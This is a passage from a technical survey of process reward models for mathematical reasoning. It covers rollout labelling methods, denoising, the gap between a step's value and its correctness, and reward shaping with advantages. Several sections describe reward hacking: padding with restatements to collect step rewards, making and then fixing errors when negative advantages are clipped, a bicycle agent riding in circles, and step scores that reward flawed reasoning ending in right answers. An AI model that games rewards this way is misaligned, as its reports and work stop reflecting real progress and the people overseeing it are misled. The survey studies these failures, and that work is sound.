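Luo and colleagues reduced the problem by first sampling 32 attempts at each question and dropping questions where all or none succeeded. Like the filter in the previous section, this one removes most of the very hard questions. For example, it has a 72% chance of dropping a question that the model solves 1% of the time.

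OmegaPRM also reuses rollouts. It stores them in a tree, and any wrong rollout that starts from a partly successful prefix can become the subject of the next binary search. To choose among them, the method gives rollout r from prefix s the priority

$$\alpha^{\,1-\hat{V}(s)}\;\beta^{\,\text{len}(r)/L},$$

with α = 0.5, β = 0.9 and L = 500 tokens, and adds a bonus for prefixes it has rarely visited. (Luo and colleagues write this priority as Q, but it is not an action value.) A 500-token wrong rollout has a priority of 0.84 if its prefix has an estimated value of 0.9, and 0.48 if the estimate is 0.1. The search thus favours mistakes that the model should have avoided, on the theory that a verifier learns most from these.

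With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 from the step-by-step method. Binary search cuts the compute for a 16-piece solution by roughly a factor of four, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Luo and colleagues trained on a random sample of 1.5 million labels.

The effect on final accuracy was much smaller. In the OmegaPRM paper, Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on MATH500, but a plain majority vote over 64 samples reached 67.2%. Weighting the vote by the OmegaPRM verifier's scores added the other 2.2 points. Weighting it by a verifier trained on step-by-step labels from the same Gemini model added nothing. With the open model Gemma 2 27B, accuracy was 54.7% for the plain vote, 55.2% with step-by-step labels and 58.2% with OmegaPRM.

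OmegaPRM does not change the sampling error of each label, since every tested prefix still gets eight rollouts. Its main experiments train on soft labels, so the target is still $V^{\mu}$. The method changes the training set by including more prefixes close to an error and providing many more labels for the verifier to average over.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) refines the search for the first error in a method called EpicPRM. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the first error tended to come earlier when the problem was harder. EpicPRM therefore starts its search nearer the beginning of the solution for hard problems and nearer the end for easy ones. It also starts with 16 rollouts and adds more until over ten attempts at the problem from scratch succeed, so a problem with a 5% success rate needs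 about 220 rollouts. Together, these changes cut the work of labelling by 64% compared with checking steps in order.

More rollouts on hard problems reduce sampling error, but EpicPRM also changes the target. It labels a step correct if

$$\frac{\hat{V}(s_t)}{\hat{V}(s_0)} > 0.5,$$

where $s_0$ is the problem with no steps. If the bare problem has a value of 0.20, a slip that lowers it to 0.02 gives a ratio of 0.1 and a label of 0. With 220 rollouts, a hard label would be 1 for that slip 99% of the time. Under the ratio rule, extra rollouts make the label more reliable instead of more lenient. Sun, Du and colleagues picked the threshold after comparing ratios with human labels on 1,000 steps.

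EpicPRM's weighting of rollouts is harder to justify. To remove the element of chance in a simple count of successes, it weights each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, which is higher when the text is less likely under the model that generated it. But random sampling already produces likely rollouts more often, so the simple share of successes is unbiased without weighting. The formula also gives extra weight to unusual rollouts.

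### Sampling more where the outcome is uncertain

A prefix with a value near 0 or 1 needs fewer rollouts than one near 0.5 to reach the same standard error. AMCS, the adaptive search method of Ma, Qi and colleagues, starts with six rollouts and adds more, up to 32, until a confidence interval around the success rate is narrow enough. It uses the Wilson interval, which gives reasonable bounds for small samples and for success rates of 0 or 1.

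AMCS spent about 20 rollouts on prefixes with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6, and about seven on those below 0.2 or above 0.8. At a value of 0.5, 20 rollouts give a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.125 for a fixed budget of 16. At a value of 0.1, seven rollouts also give a standard error of 0.11, compared with 0.075 for 16. So AMCS mostly evens out the error across prefixes and uses fewer rollouts on those with values near 0 or 1. The difference between two labels still has a standard error of about 0.16, which is too large to detect a change of 0.05.

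Using the results to decide when to stop sampling also introduces a small bias. A prefix with a true value of 0.30 has a 12% chance of failing its first six rollouts and almost no chance of passing all six. If sampling tends to stop early after six identical results, it leaves more underestimates than overestimates uncorrected, so the average label is slightly below 0.30.

AMCS sorts rollouts into three clusters by length and by the model's confidence in them, and draws more samples when a cluster looks uncertain. The clusters affect only how long sampling continues, because the final label weights each cluster's success rate by its number of rollouts, which gives the total number of successes divided by the total number of rollouts. The target is therefore still $V^{\mu}$, apart from the stopping bias. The verifier trains on these soft labels.

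A second adaptive part selects which solutions to extend. It uses a priority much like OmegaPRM's, but shifts over time from exploring new paths to following promising ones.

The AMCS verifier was usually the best of those tested, by modest margins. When it chose among four solutions by GLM-4-9B, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 31.7%, compared with 30.9% for the best alternative, a verifier trained on human labels. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adaptive sampling, because the verifiers also differ in their training problems and, in some cases, their base models. Ma, Qi and colleagues also describe their training problems as coming from MATH500 and GSM8K, and MATH500 is one of the four test sets, so the verifier may have been trained on test problems. On the Olympiad problems, where this concern doesn't arise, the AMCS verifier scored 19.3% with the same solver, and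 Math-Shepherd scored 19.6%.

### Denoising and the change of target

In papers on "denoising", noise means any disagreement between a rollout label and a human judgement of the step. Some of this disagreement is sampling error, which more rollouts would remove. The rest would remain even with unlimited rollouts, because a policy can recover from a wrong step or fail after a right one. Removing it requires a target other than the value.

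Ding and colleagues measured both kinds of disagreement on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first error. They sampled eight rollouts per step, labeled the first step where all eight failed as the error, and compared that label with the human mark. Labels that came too early were concentrated on questions that the rollout policy rarely solved. When the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong solver, labels tended to come too late on questions it usually solved, because it could correct the mistake.

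Their method, SCAN, therefore starts with the policy's success rate on the bare question, which they call self-confidence ($V^{\mu}(s_0)$ in the notation used here). For each of 7,500 MATH questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model writes 64 or 128 solutions. SCAN then handles them as follows.

- It drops questions with low self-confidence.
- Correct solutions to the remaining questions become positive examples without any rollouts.
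- Wrong solutions get eight rollouts per step, from the first step until all eight fail. The step where this happens counts as the first error.
- Steps more than two before the error get a label of 1, and the error gets 0. The two steps just before it get the soft label divided by self-confidence, with a maximum of 1.

The procedure takes 6% of the compute of ordinary Monte Carlo labelling. Dropping low-confidence questions also makes false alarms rare. Eight rollouts from a sound prefix with a value of 0.75 all fail about once in 65,000 tries. However, the verifier is not trained on questions that its rollout policy finds hard.

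Dividing by self-confidence is meant to make labels from strong and weak policies agree, but it does so only if a mistake lowers both success rates by the same proportion. If an error lowers a strong policy's success rate from 0.90 to 0.60 and a weak one's from 0.30 to 0.03, the adjusted labels are 0.67 and 0.10, still far apart. Capping the labels at 1 also removes any rise above the starting value, so they cannot reward a step for making the problem easier than it was at the start. On high-confidence questions, the success rate has little room to rise anyway.

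On ProcessBench, SCAN's procedure reduced the share of noisy examples from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the rollout policy, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of two SCAN verifiers of the same size, the one with more training data (197,000 examples from three rollout policies) reached an F1 score of 59.1. F1 here combines accuracy on faulty solutions, where the verifier must find the first error, with accuracy on correct ones. Ding and colleagues present this as a rise from 19.9, the score of the underlying language model when asked directly to find errors. A fairer test of the denoising compares two verifiers trained on 100,000 examples each, both also filtered by a larger judge model, where denoising raised F1 from 52.5 to 60.8.

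The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. The SCAN verifier trained on 197,000 examples averaged 70.1% accuracy over four test sets when picking from eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A majority vote averaged 68.7%, and a perfect selector would have averaged 75.7%.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, more openly abandon the value as a target, arguing that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which policy continues from it. They start from hard labels with K = 8 on about a million steps. They then use a second language model to check each successful rollout, and count the rollout as a failure if a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. The label becomes 1 only if some rollout succeeds without correcting the step.

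Before this correction, hard labels agreed with the human labels in PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset, only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the rollout policy. Wang and colleagues found 86% agreement on grade-school problems. Larger policies barely raised agreement, which was 61.0%, 61.0% and 63.1% for general-purpose Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, agreement rose to between 67% and 69%, so almost a third of the labels still disagreed with the human labels.

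The second stage of the method is meant to correct the remaining label errors during training. After a first round, the verifier rescores all the steps. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label, and a new verifier is trained on the updated labels. The threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds.

This reduces sampling error but also changes the target. If a group of similar steps has hard labels that average 0.57, and the verifier has learned to score them all 0.57, a threshold of 0.3 replaces every 0 and 1 with 0.57. This removes the sampling noise and keeps the average. If the labels and scores average 0.90 instead, the 1s stay because they are within 0.3 of the score, but the 0s become 0.90, so the average rises to 0.99. Similarly, an average of 0.10 falls to 0.01. Confident scores therefore move towards 0 or 1, which suits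 a yes/no judgement of correctness but takes them further from any probability of success. The method also has no independent way to tell a wrong label from a confident mistake by the verifier.

F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original hard labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. When choosing among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the three verifiers averaged 71.5%, 74.7% and 75.9% over four test sets. A majority vote scored 75.8%, and a single answer generated without sampling scored 72.7%, so using the verifier trained on the original hard labels was worse than using no verifier.

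## A high value does not mean a correct step

A value function predicts whether a solution will end in the right answer, but many people who use step verifiers want to know whether the step just written is right. These two judgments mostly agree on easy problems but often differ on hard ones, which causes much of the argument about process rewards.

### Correctness does not depend on a policy

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the text before it. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their annotators a longer list of errors that also includes misapplied concepts and missing justifications.

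Judging steps one at a time gets awkward after the first error. If a solution finds x = 2 where it should find x = 3, the next line may do flawless algebra on the wrong number. Researchers therefore usually label whole prefixes. Let c(s) be 1 if every step in prefix s is correct, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$c\big((s,a)\big) \le c(s),$$

because adding steps cannot remove an error that is already there. Value, by contrast, can rise or fall at any step. And c needs no superscript, since it depends only on the text and not on which model finishes it.

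Four cases, with invented figures, show how far apart the two can be.

| Step | Correct? | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong sign that the policy usually notices and fixes | No | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| A valid substitution that leads to an integral the policy cannot do | Yes | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| A restatement of the question | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| An unsupported guess at the final answer, which happens to be right | No | 0.20 | 1.00 |

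Here both wrong steps have higher values than both correct ones, so no minimum value would accept the correct steps and reject the wrong ones. The change in value doesn't work either, because the guess raises the value most and the valid substitution lowers it most.

The substitution scores badly only because this policy is bad at integrals. (In the Game of 24, a valid step can even have a value of zero under every policy.) The restatement keeps the value the prefix already had, so it would score 0.90 if a strong solver took over. The guess ends the trace with the right answer, so its value is 1 by definition.

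Changing the rollout policy μ doesn't solve the problem. A stronger μ would finish the integral, but it would also repair more sign errors. For value to match correctness, μ would have to make no mistakes and never repair an earlier one, and even then value would reflect only errors that change the answer. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, larger general-purpose policies barely improved agreement with human labels, and the highest F1, 0.698, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

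### Three sources of labels, two tests

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) gives the most informative comparison of the two targets. The team first built a step verifier in the usual way, with eight rollouts per step, but it was poor at locating errors and no better than a majority vote at choosing answers. To find out why, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of three sets of labels.

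The first two datasets used the same 860,000 solutions. One had hard labels from rollouts, and the other had labels from a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step directly. The third was PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' human-labelled data, which had 264,000 samples after duplicates of test problems were removed.

They tested each verifier in two ways. The first test used ProcessBench to measure how well the verifier located the first error in a solution, reported as an F1 score. In the second, called best-of-8, the verifier chose one of eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and only the chosen solution's final answer was scored.

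| Source of labels | Samples | Average F1, ProcessBench | Average accuracy, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The two tests rank the verifiers in opposite orders, but the human-labelled verifier leads by 16 points at locating errors and trails by only one point at choosing answers. More than two thirds of that point comes from Minerva Math, one of the seven test sets. A majority vote without any verifier scored 66.2, so none of the three verifiers was much use for choosing answers from this solver.

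The results by difficulty fit the idea that the rollout-trained verifier had learned something close to value. On grade-school problems it had the best F1 of the three verifiers, 74.0. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it passed only 41.3% of the fully sound solutions, while the judge-trained verifier passed 97.1% and the one trained on human labels passed 87.3%. Sound steps on hard problems often have low values, so a verifier that has learned value will flag them. These false alarms also lower its score on faulty solutions, because flagging a sound early step counts as missing the real error. It located the first error in 12.7% of the faulty OlympiadBench solutions, against 24.7% for the judge-trained verifier and 35.7% for the one trained on human labels.

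Besides assigning low values on hard problems, a model can fail by missing errors. When the same base model was trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, which cover easier problems, it accepted 93.8% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

### Why the tests rank the verifiers differently

Best-of-8 gives full marks to a right answer that comes from flawed work. This matters because such solutions are common in ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues sampled solutions with right answers from twelve open models from 2024 and had experts check the steps. The experts found errors in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

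A verifier that judged correctness perfectly would still do well at best-of-8. If any of the eight candidates is sound throughout, the verifier picks it and gets the right answer. It could choose a wrong answer over a right one only on problems where every right answer came from flawed work. Real verifiers miss errors, so they make this mistake more often. A verifier may catch the flaw in a candidate with the right answer, miss the flaw in one with the wrong answer, and choose the second. If it had missed both flaws, it might have chosen the first.

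Zhang and colleagues scored each solution by the product of its step scores. This makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, but it makes little sense if the scores are values. For example, a solution whose prefixes have values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0 gets a score of 0.108. Restating the problem at the start would add another factor of 0.2 and cut the score to 0.022, although the final answer would be just as certain.

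When step scores are values, the natural choice is to rate a whole solution by its last score. In the experiments, this worked clearly better than the product or the minimum for verifiers trained on rollouts, but worse for those trained on human or judge labels. The rollout-trained verifier therefore came first of the three at best-of-8 even though the scoring rule didn't suit it. But the last score comes after the final answer, where value equals the outcome reward R, so a verifier used this way acts as an outcome verifier and its scores for the earlier steps are not used.

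They also found that several public verifiers gave their lowest score to the last step in over 40% of solutions, and took this as a sign that these verifiers had drifted from scoring steps to scoring answers. The drift may be smaller than it looks, because a true value function falls to its minimum of zero at the end of every failed solution, and some of these verifiers were trained on rollout labels from the start.

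### Consensus filtering

To fix this, they kept a training solution only if the rollout labels and the model judge's labels had the first error at the same step, or both had no error. In the rollout labels, the first error is the first step from which all eight continuations fail. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions.

The filter works because the two methods tend to make different mistakes. When the policy repairs an error, the judge can flag the error while the rollouts miss it. When a sound step leads somewhere the policy can't finish, the rollouts flag the step, but the judge may not. Dropping the solutions where the two methods disagree leaves mostly those where value and correctness point to the same step. On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on the remaining data did far better than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all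 the judge's labels. In best-of-8, the three were nearly equal.

When a plausible but flawed solution reaches the right answer, its rollouts succeed. If the judge also misses the flaw, both checks still mark every step as correct.

For this purpose, hard and soft labels did about equally well on three million unfiltered samples, but hard labels were substantially better on both tests after filtering cut the data to 1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons: correctness is a yes-or-no matter, so a soft label below 1 on a correct step blurs the distinction, and soft labels are noisy because each is a share of only eight rollouts.

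The first reason can be made more precise. The filter compares only the position of the first error, so it removes many of the wrong hard labels. It does nothing about the spread of soft labels among sound steps, which may be 1.0 on an easy problem and 0.25 on a hard one. A verifier trained on them still has to learn how hard the problem is. The same reasoning explains another of their results, that raising the share of successful rollouts needed for a positive label made both tests worse. (Luo and colleagues, who had no such filter, found that soft labels classified steps better.)

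The final 7-billion-parameter verifier reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% at best-of-8, 1.4 points above the majority vote. So a verifier can be better at both judging steps and choosing answers, even though the earlier comparison gave opposite rankings on the two tasks.

Later work has not made human or judge labels unnecessary for locating errors. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses only final answers, without rollouts, but aims at correctness instead of value. The verifier gives each prefix an error probability $p_t$, and training fits a weighted average of these to whether the final answer was wrong:

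$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t \propto e^{p_t/\alpha}.$$

The weights favour the most suspicious prefixes, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. A prefix that appears in a successful solution should get a low error probability even if it usually leads to failure, so the ideal score is not a value. It is closer to a hard label with unlimited rollouts. Both have the same weakness when flawed work reaches the right answer, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. With Math-Shepherd's solutions and the same base model as Zhang and colleagues, they reached an average F1 of 40.2, compared with 27.8 for hard rollout labels. Human labels had given 56.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a verifier trained on pseudo-labels, and finds Zhang and colleagues' verifier the strongest overall.

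### Is the gap an error in the labels?

Zhang and colleagues treat the gap between rollout labels and correctness as noise, as do Xie and colleagues. If a step verifier is meant to check work, then denoising methods correct errors in the labels, and the closer the labels get to human marks, the better.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step reward is good if it helps the policy reach right answers, since that is the purpose of search and reinforcement learning. They think mathematical correctness is the wrong target because a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it discovers a solution. They prefer to reward the change in value, measured under a separate prover policy, rather than value itself.

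Rewarding each correct step does not distinguish useful steps from idle ones, so a policy could restate the question indefinitely and earn full reward for every step. This is an argument for rewarding the change in value instead. But any reward that comes only from final answers, including the change in value, will favour a guess that happens to be right.

Part of the disagreement comes from the double meaning of "process reward model" noted earlier. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, acknowledge both meanings and use the term for step correctness. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, come close to using both. They present their goal as supervising the logical validity of steps, but they label each step using the success rate of rollouts after it or the change in that rate. They test the resulting model on ProcessBench, which measures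 correctness.

Several disagreements would disappear if everyone specified whether they meant V, the expected future success, or c, the step's correctness. Nobody in this debate denies that rollouts estimate future success, or that future success can differ from correctness. Once the target is specified, there is no further question of whether a model trained on rollouts is "really" a process reward model. It is fair to call its labels noisy if the target is c, but if the target is V, the only noise is sampling error. Both sides also agree that the raw value is a poor score for a single step. Zhang and colleagues object that it measures future success rather than the step itself, and Setlur and colleagues object that it mixes the step's contribution with how promising the prefix already was.

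Two real disagreements would remain. The first is an empirical one about which signal produces a better solver for the same compute, and a one-point difference at best-of-8 is very little evidence either way. The second is about aims, and concerns whether a right answer from unsound work should count as a success. Perhaps it should for someone who only needs the number, but it clearly shouldn't for a proof, where the reasoning is the product.

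### Errors that models repair

Recent reasoning models write long traces in which they often check and revise their own work, so repaired errors are no longer rare. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's trace at five points, altered the text there, for instance by adding a wrong step, and sampled eight continuations. Most models nearly always recovered. The strongest two stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by normal reasoning.

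Rollout labels would miss nearly all of these errors. If each of eight continuations recovers with probability 0.9, all eight fail about once in 100 million tries, so the wrong step practically always gets a hard label of 1. Its soft label would average 0.9, higher than the soft labels of many correct steps on harder problems.

How much an error lowers the value depends heavily on which model continues the trace. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got a majority of its eight continuations right on 65.3% of problems when it resumed its own altered traces. When QwQ-32B continued the same traces, the figure was 97.1%. Changing the model that had written the beginning changed the result by only about two points.

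Recovering from a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models, and almost five times as long for the ninth. Without a discount for length, the value of a step does not reflect this extra length.

These results probably overstate how well models repair their own mistakes. Another model wrote the wrong steps, which may make them easier to notice, and all the problems were ones the models could already solve. Other studies are less encouraging:

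- *First Try Matters* (2025) looked at what reasoning models write after their first candidate answer. The gains from training on such reflections came from better first answers, not from corrected mistakes.
- *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) slightly altered a correct first step, and found that the error could carry through and substantially lower final accuracy.
- *FoE* (2026) found that in later solutions within the same trace, models mostly refused to correct an error or made only a show of correcting it.

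*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) classifies a model's response to a corrupted step as ignoring it, correcting it, or building on it. Only building on it is likely to lower the value much. Even then, the value cannot fall far if it was already near zero, as it was on the very hard problems in *InT*. A fall in value is therefore most useful for finding errors on problems of medium difficulty, where the policy has a fair chance of success but often fails to recover from an error.

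Verifiers meant to judge correctness also have trouble with repaired solutions. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three public verifiers on two sets of solutions with right answers, one free of errors and one containing errors that the solver later fixed. Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter verifier accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones. The rates were 93% and 59% for Skywork's verifier, and 79% and 27% for Math-Shepherd. A good value function would score a repaired solution highly by the end, so Math-Shepherd's result suggests that training on short solutions had not prepared it for long ones.

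Under the definition of c above, a solution stays wrong even after a later step repairs it, which is not what a verifier of long reasoning should do. Yang, He and colleagues replace the definition with two rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, and a step that fixes the error or starts a sound new approach is correct. Rollouts can't apply these rules because they only show whether the final answer was right, so the labels came from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Human checkers agreed with 96.3% of its judgements. Hard rollout labels also depended on the rollout policy. Two policies gave the same label to only 79% of steps, and they agreed less as solutions got longer.

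### Judging steps by where they lead

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench with oversight in mind. As models take on work that people find hard to check, a tool that locates errors would help people supervise them. Rollout labels measure only how often continuations from a step reach the accepted answer, so a verifier trained on them may not locate errors, even though it reads the reasoning and scores every step.

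A step score learned from rollouts can be high for an unsound argument if arguments of that kind tend to reach the accepted answer. It can also be high for shorthand that no person could follow, as long as the rollout policy can continue from it. If the accepted answer is itself wrong, the score will be higher for reasoning that leads to that mistake. Gadetsky and colleagues warn that rewarding only final answers can reinforce incorrect reasoning that happens to end correctly. Step scores learned from rollouts carry the same risk because they also depend on whether the final answer is accepted.

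ProcessBench tests for this failure with 521 solutions that have right answers but flawed steps. Zhang and colleagues' base model located the error in an average of 3.8% of them when trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, and in 38.2% when trained on human labels. Their filtered verifiers located the error in 53.9% with 7 billion parameters and 58.1% with 72 billion.

Correctness labels also have limits. Although the ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions, Zheng and colleagues had to discard about 30% of the solutions, mostly because too few annotators agreed on where the first error was.

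## Progress: rewarding the change in value

Even if only final answers matter, the value after a step is a poor grade for that step, because most of that value may have been there already. Restating the question scores 0.90 if the solution was already 90% likely to succeed, while a step that raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.30 scores only 0.30. The advantage, which is the change in value, is 0 for the restatement and +0.20 for the other step.

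### Ranking steps during search

Setlur and colleagues illustrate the problem with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions (the beam), samples next steps from each, and retains the highest-scoring results. In their example, the beam has room for two prefixes. Ranking by Q keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20. These invented values would produce that result:

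| Step | Value before | Value after (Q) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1, step A | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Prefix 1, step B | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Prefix 2, step C | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

Ranking by Q keeps steps A and B, so the search drops prefix 2 just as it starts to improve. It keeps step B only because that step came from a promising prefix.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how much search remains. If the policy had to finish the two surviving prefixes immediately, with one attempt each, keeping A and B would give an 86.5% chance of at least one right answer, and keeping A and C would give 82%, so ranking by Q would be better. The argument for ranking by advantage is that a longer search may gain more from a second approach than from a slightly damaged copy of the first. Setlur and colleagues don't claim that ranking by Q always hurts, and the problem disappears if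 the beam is large enough to keep every prefix. Their score for each step still includes Q. It is Q + αA, where α sets the weight of the advantage, and in the table any α above 0.6 ranks C above B.

Q and the advantage rank steps from the same prefix identically, because they differ only by V(s), which is the same for all of those steps. The choice between them matters when a search compares steps from different prefixes, or when training adds up the scores along a trace.

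### The advantages along a trace sum to the outcome

Let $s_0$ be the bare problem, and let each step $a_t$ extend the prefix $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, until the trace ends at $s_T$. When we add the advantages, every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V^{\mu}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_t)\big] = V^{\mu}(s_T) - V^{\mu}(s_0) = R - V^{\mu}(s_0).$$

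This is a telescoping sum. Song and colleagues use it for tokens, with μ as the policy that wrote the trace, but the derivation holds whichever model wrote the trace, because $V^{\mu}$ assigns a fixed number to each prefix.

Suppose a correct four-step solution has a value of 0.20 before the first step and values of 0.60, 0.55, 0.90 and 1 after the four steps, all under one rollout policy. The advantages are +0.40, −0.05, +0.35 and +0.10, for a total of 0.80. Under a stronger policy, the values might be 0.80, 0.95, 0.93, 0.99 and 1, with advantages of +0.15, −0.02, +0.06 and +0.01, for a total of 0.20. A wrong solution to the same problem would total −0.20 under the weaker policy and −0.80 under the stronger one. Under both policies, the correct solution's total is exactly 1 higher than the wrong one's, as it is under the outcome reward. The rollout policy therefore changes how credit is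 spread over the steps without changing how whole solutions compare.

Raw values add up instead of canceling. A policy rewarded with Q at every step receives the current value again each time it writes a step, so ten restatements at a value of 0.90 bring a total reward of 9, far more than the reward for a right answer. The same restatements have a total advantage of zero. The advantages of a mistake that lowers the value by 0.18 and a correction that restores it also sum to zero. But if a developer rounded negative advantages up to zero, the policy would gain 0.18 every time it made a mistake and fixed it.

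### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem long before they trained language models. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle. The agent got a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and it ended up riding in circles around its starting point.

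A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for the change:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. They proved that adding F to the original reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only rewards of this form are guaranteed to do so.

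The proof depends on how F changes action values. In Klassen's slides, the action value under the new reward is Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for every policy, not only the best one. All actions available in a state lose the same amount, so their order stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misreading of this result by noting that single moves around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. But shaping adds the same constant to every policy's total from a given starting state, so going in circles gains no extra shaping reward in total.

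Step advantages fit this form exactly. With no discount, let Φ be $V^{\mu}$ for unfinished prefixes and 0 for finished traces, and keep the outcome reward R at the end. The reward is then $V^{\mu}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_t)$ for every step before the last and $R - V^{\mu}(s_{T-1})$ for the last step, which are the advantages under μ. Rewarding step advantages is therefore the same as shaping the outcome reward with μ's value function as the potential.

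It is easy to forget to set the potential to zero at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that, without a discount, an episode's total shaped reward equals its original total plus the final potential minus the initial one. Only the final potential depends on what the agent does. In the paper's example, one end state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without a discount, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no original reward.

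Reasoning models can run into this problem when, for example, a trace reaches the length limit before giving an answer. Suppose the value starts at 0.20 and is 0.60 when the trace is cut off. If the reward is only the change in value so far, the trace keeps +0.40 without having answered. A final step that lowers the value to the outcome reward, R = 0, corrects this.

The other risk comes from a learned verifier f whose score for the finished solution differs from R. If training adds the changes in f to the outcome reward with weight α, the total is R + α(f(s_T) − f(s_0)). With α = 2, a wrong solution that the verifier scores at 0.9 gets 1.8, and a correct one that it scores at 0.3 gets 1.6, before subtracting the αf(s_0) they share. Replacing f(s_T) with R or 0 corrects the ranking. With R, the total is (1 + α)R minus a constant, so it ranks solutions exactly as R does.

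If shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, it can only help by making training find that policy faster. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for several learning algorithms, adding potential differences to the reward produces the same updates as starting the learner's action values at the potentials. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, because the learner can then find the best next step by choosing the one with the highest immediate reward.

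Preserving the optimal policy can also be a drawback, because the outcome reward doesn't penalise padding and shaping that preserves the optimal policy doesn't add an overall penalty for it. *SHAPE* (2026) deliberately gives up this preservation guarantee by multiplying the potential after each reasoning segment by a discount that depends on the segment's length. A restatement is then penalised by (1 − γ) times the current potential, where γ is the discount. With γ = 0.95, the penalty is 0.045 when success is 90% likely but only 0.01 when it is 20% likely, so it is largest for padding after the hard part is over.

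### The performance difference lemma

The telescoping identity describes a single trace. If we average it over traces written by a policy π, the average of R is π's own success rate, which gives

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\mu}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{traces from } \pi}\left[\sum_{t} A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

This is the performance difference lemma. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved it for endless tasks with discounted rewards. The version above, for tasks that end, is an exercise in the course note *Performance Difference Lemma*. For example, if π solves a problem 20% of the time and μ solves it 80% of the time, the advantages of π's steps under μ sum to −0.60 on average.

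The lemma also covers tool use. When tool results are uncertain, the advantages along one trace no longer sum exactly to R minus the starting value, but the discrepancy averages out over many traces.

Since $V^{\mu}(s_0)$ doesn't depend on π, the π with the largest average sum of advantages also has the highest success rate. But the average is over the prefixes that π reaches, and Kakade and Langford stress that this differs from an average over the prefixes that the old policy reached. A new policy may choose steps that look good at the old policy's prefixes but lead to new ones where it does badly. Any method that holds the prefixes fixed while it improves the steps therefore loses the lemma's guarantee.

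### A proof for advantages and a counterexample for Q

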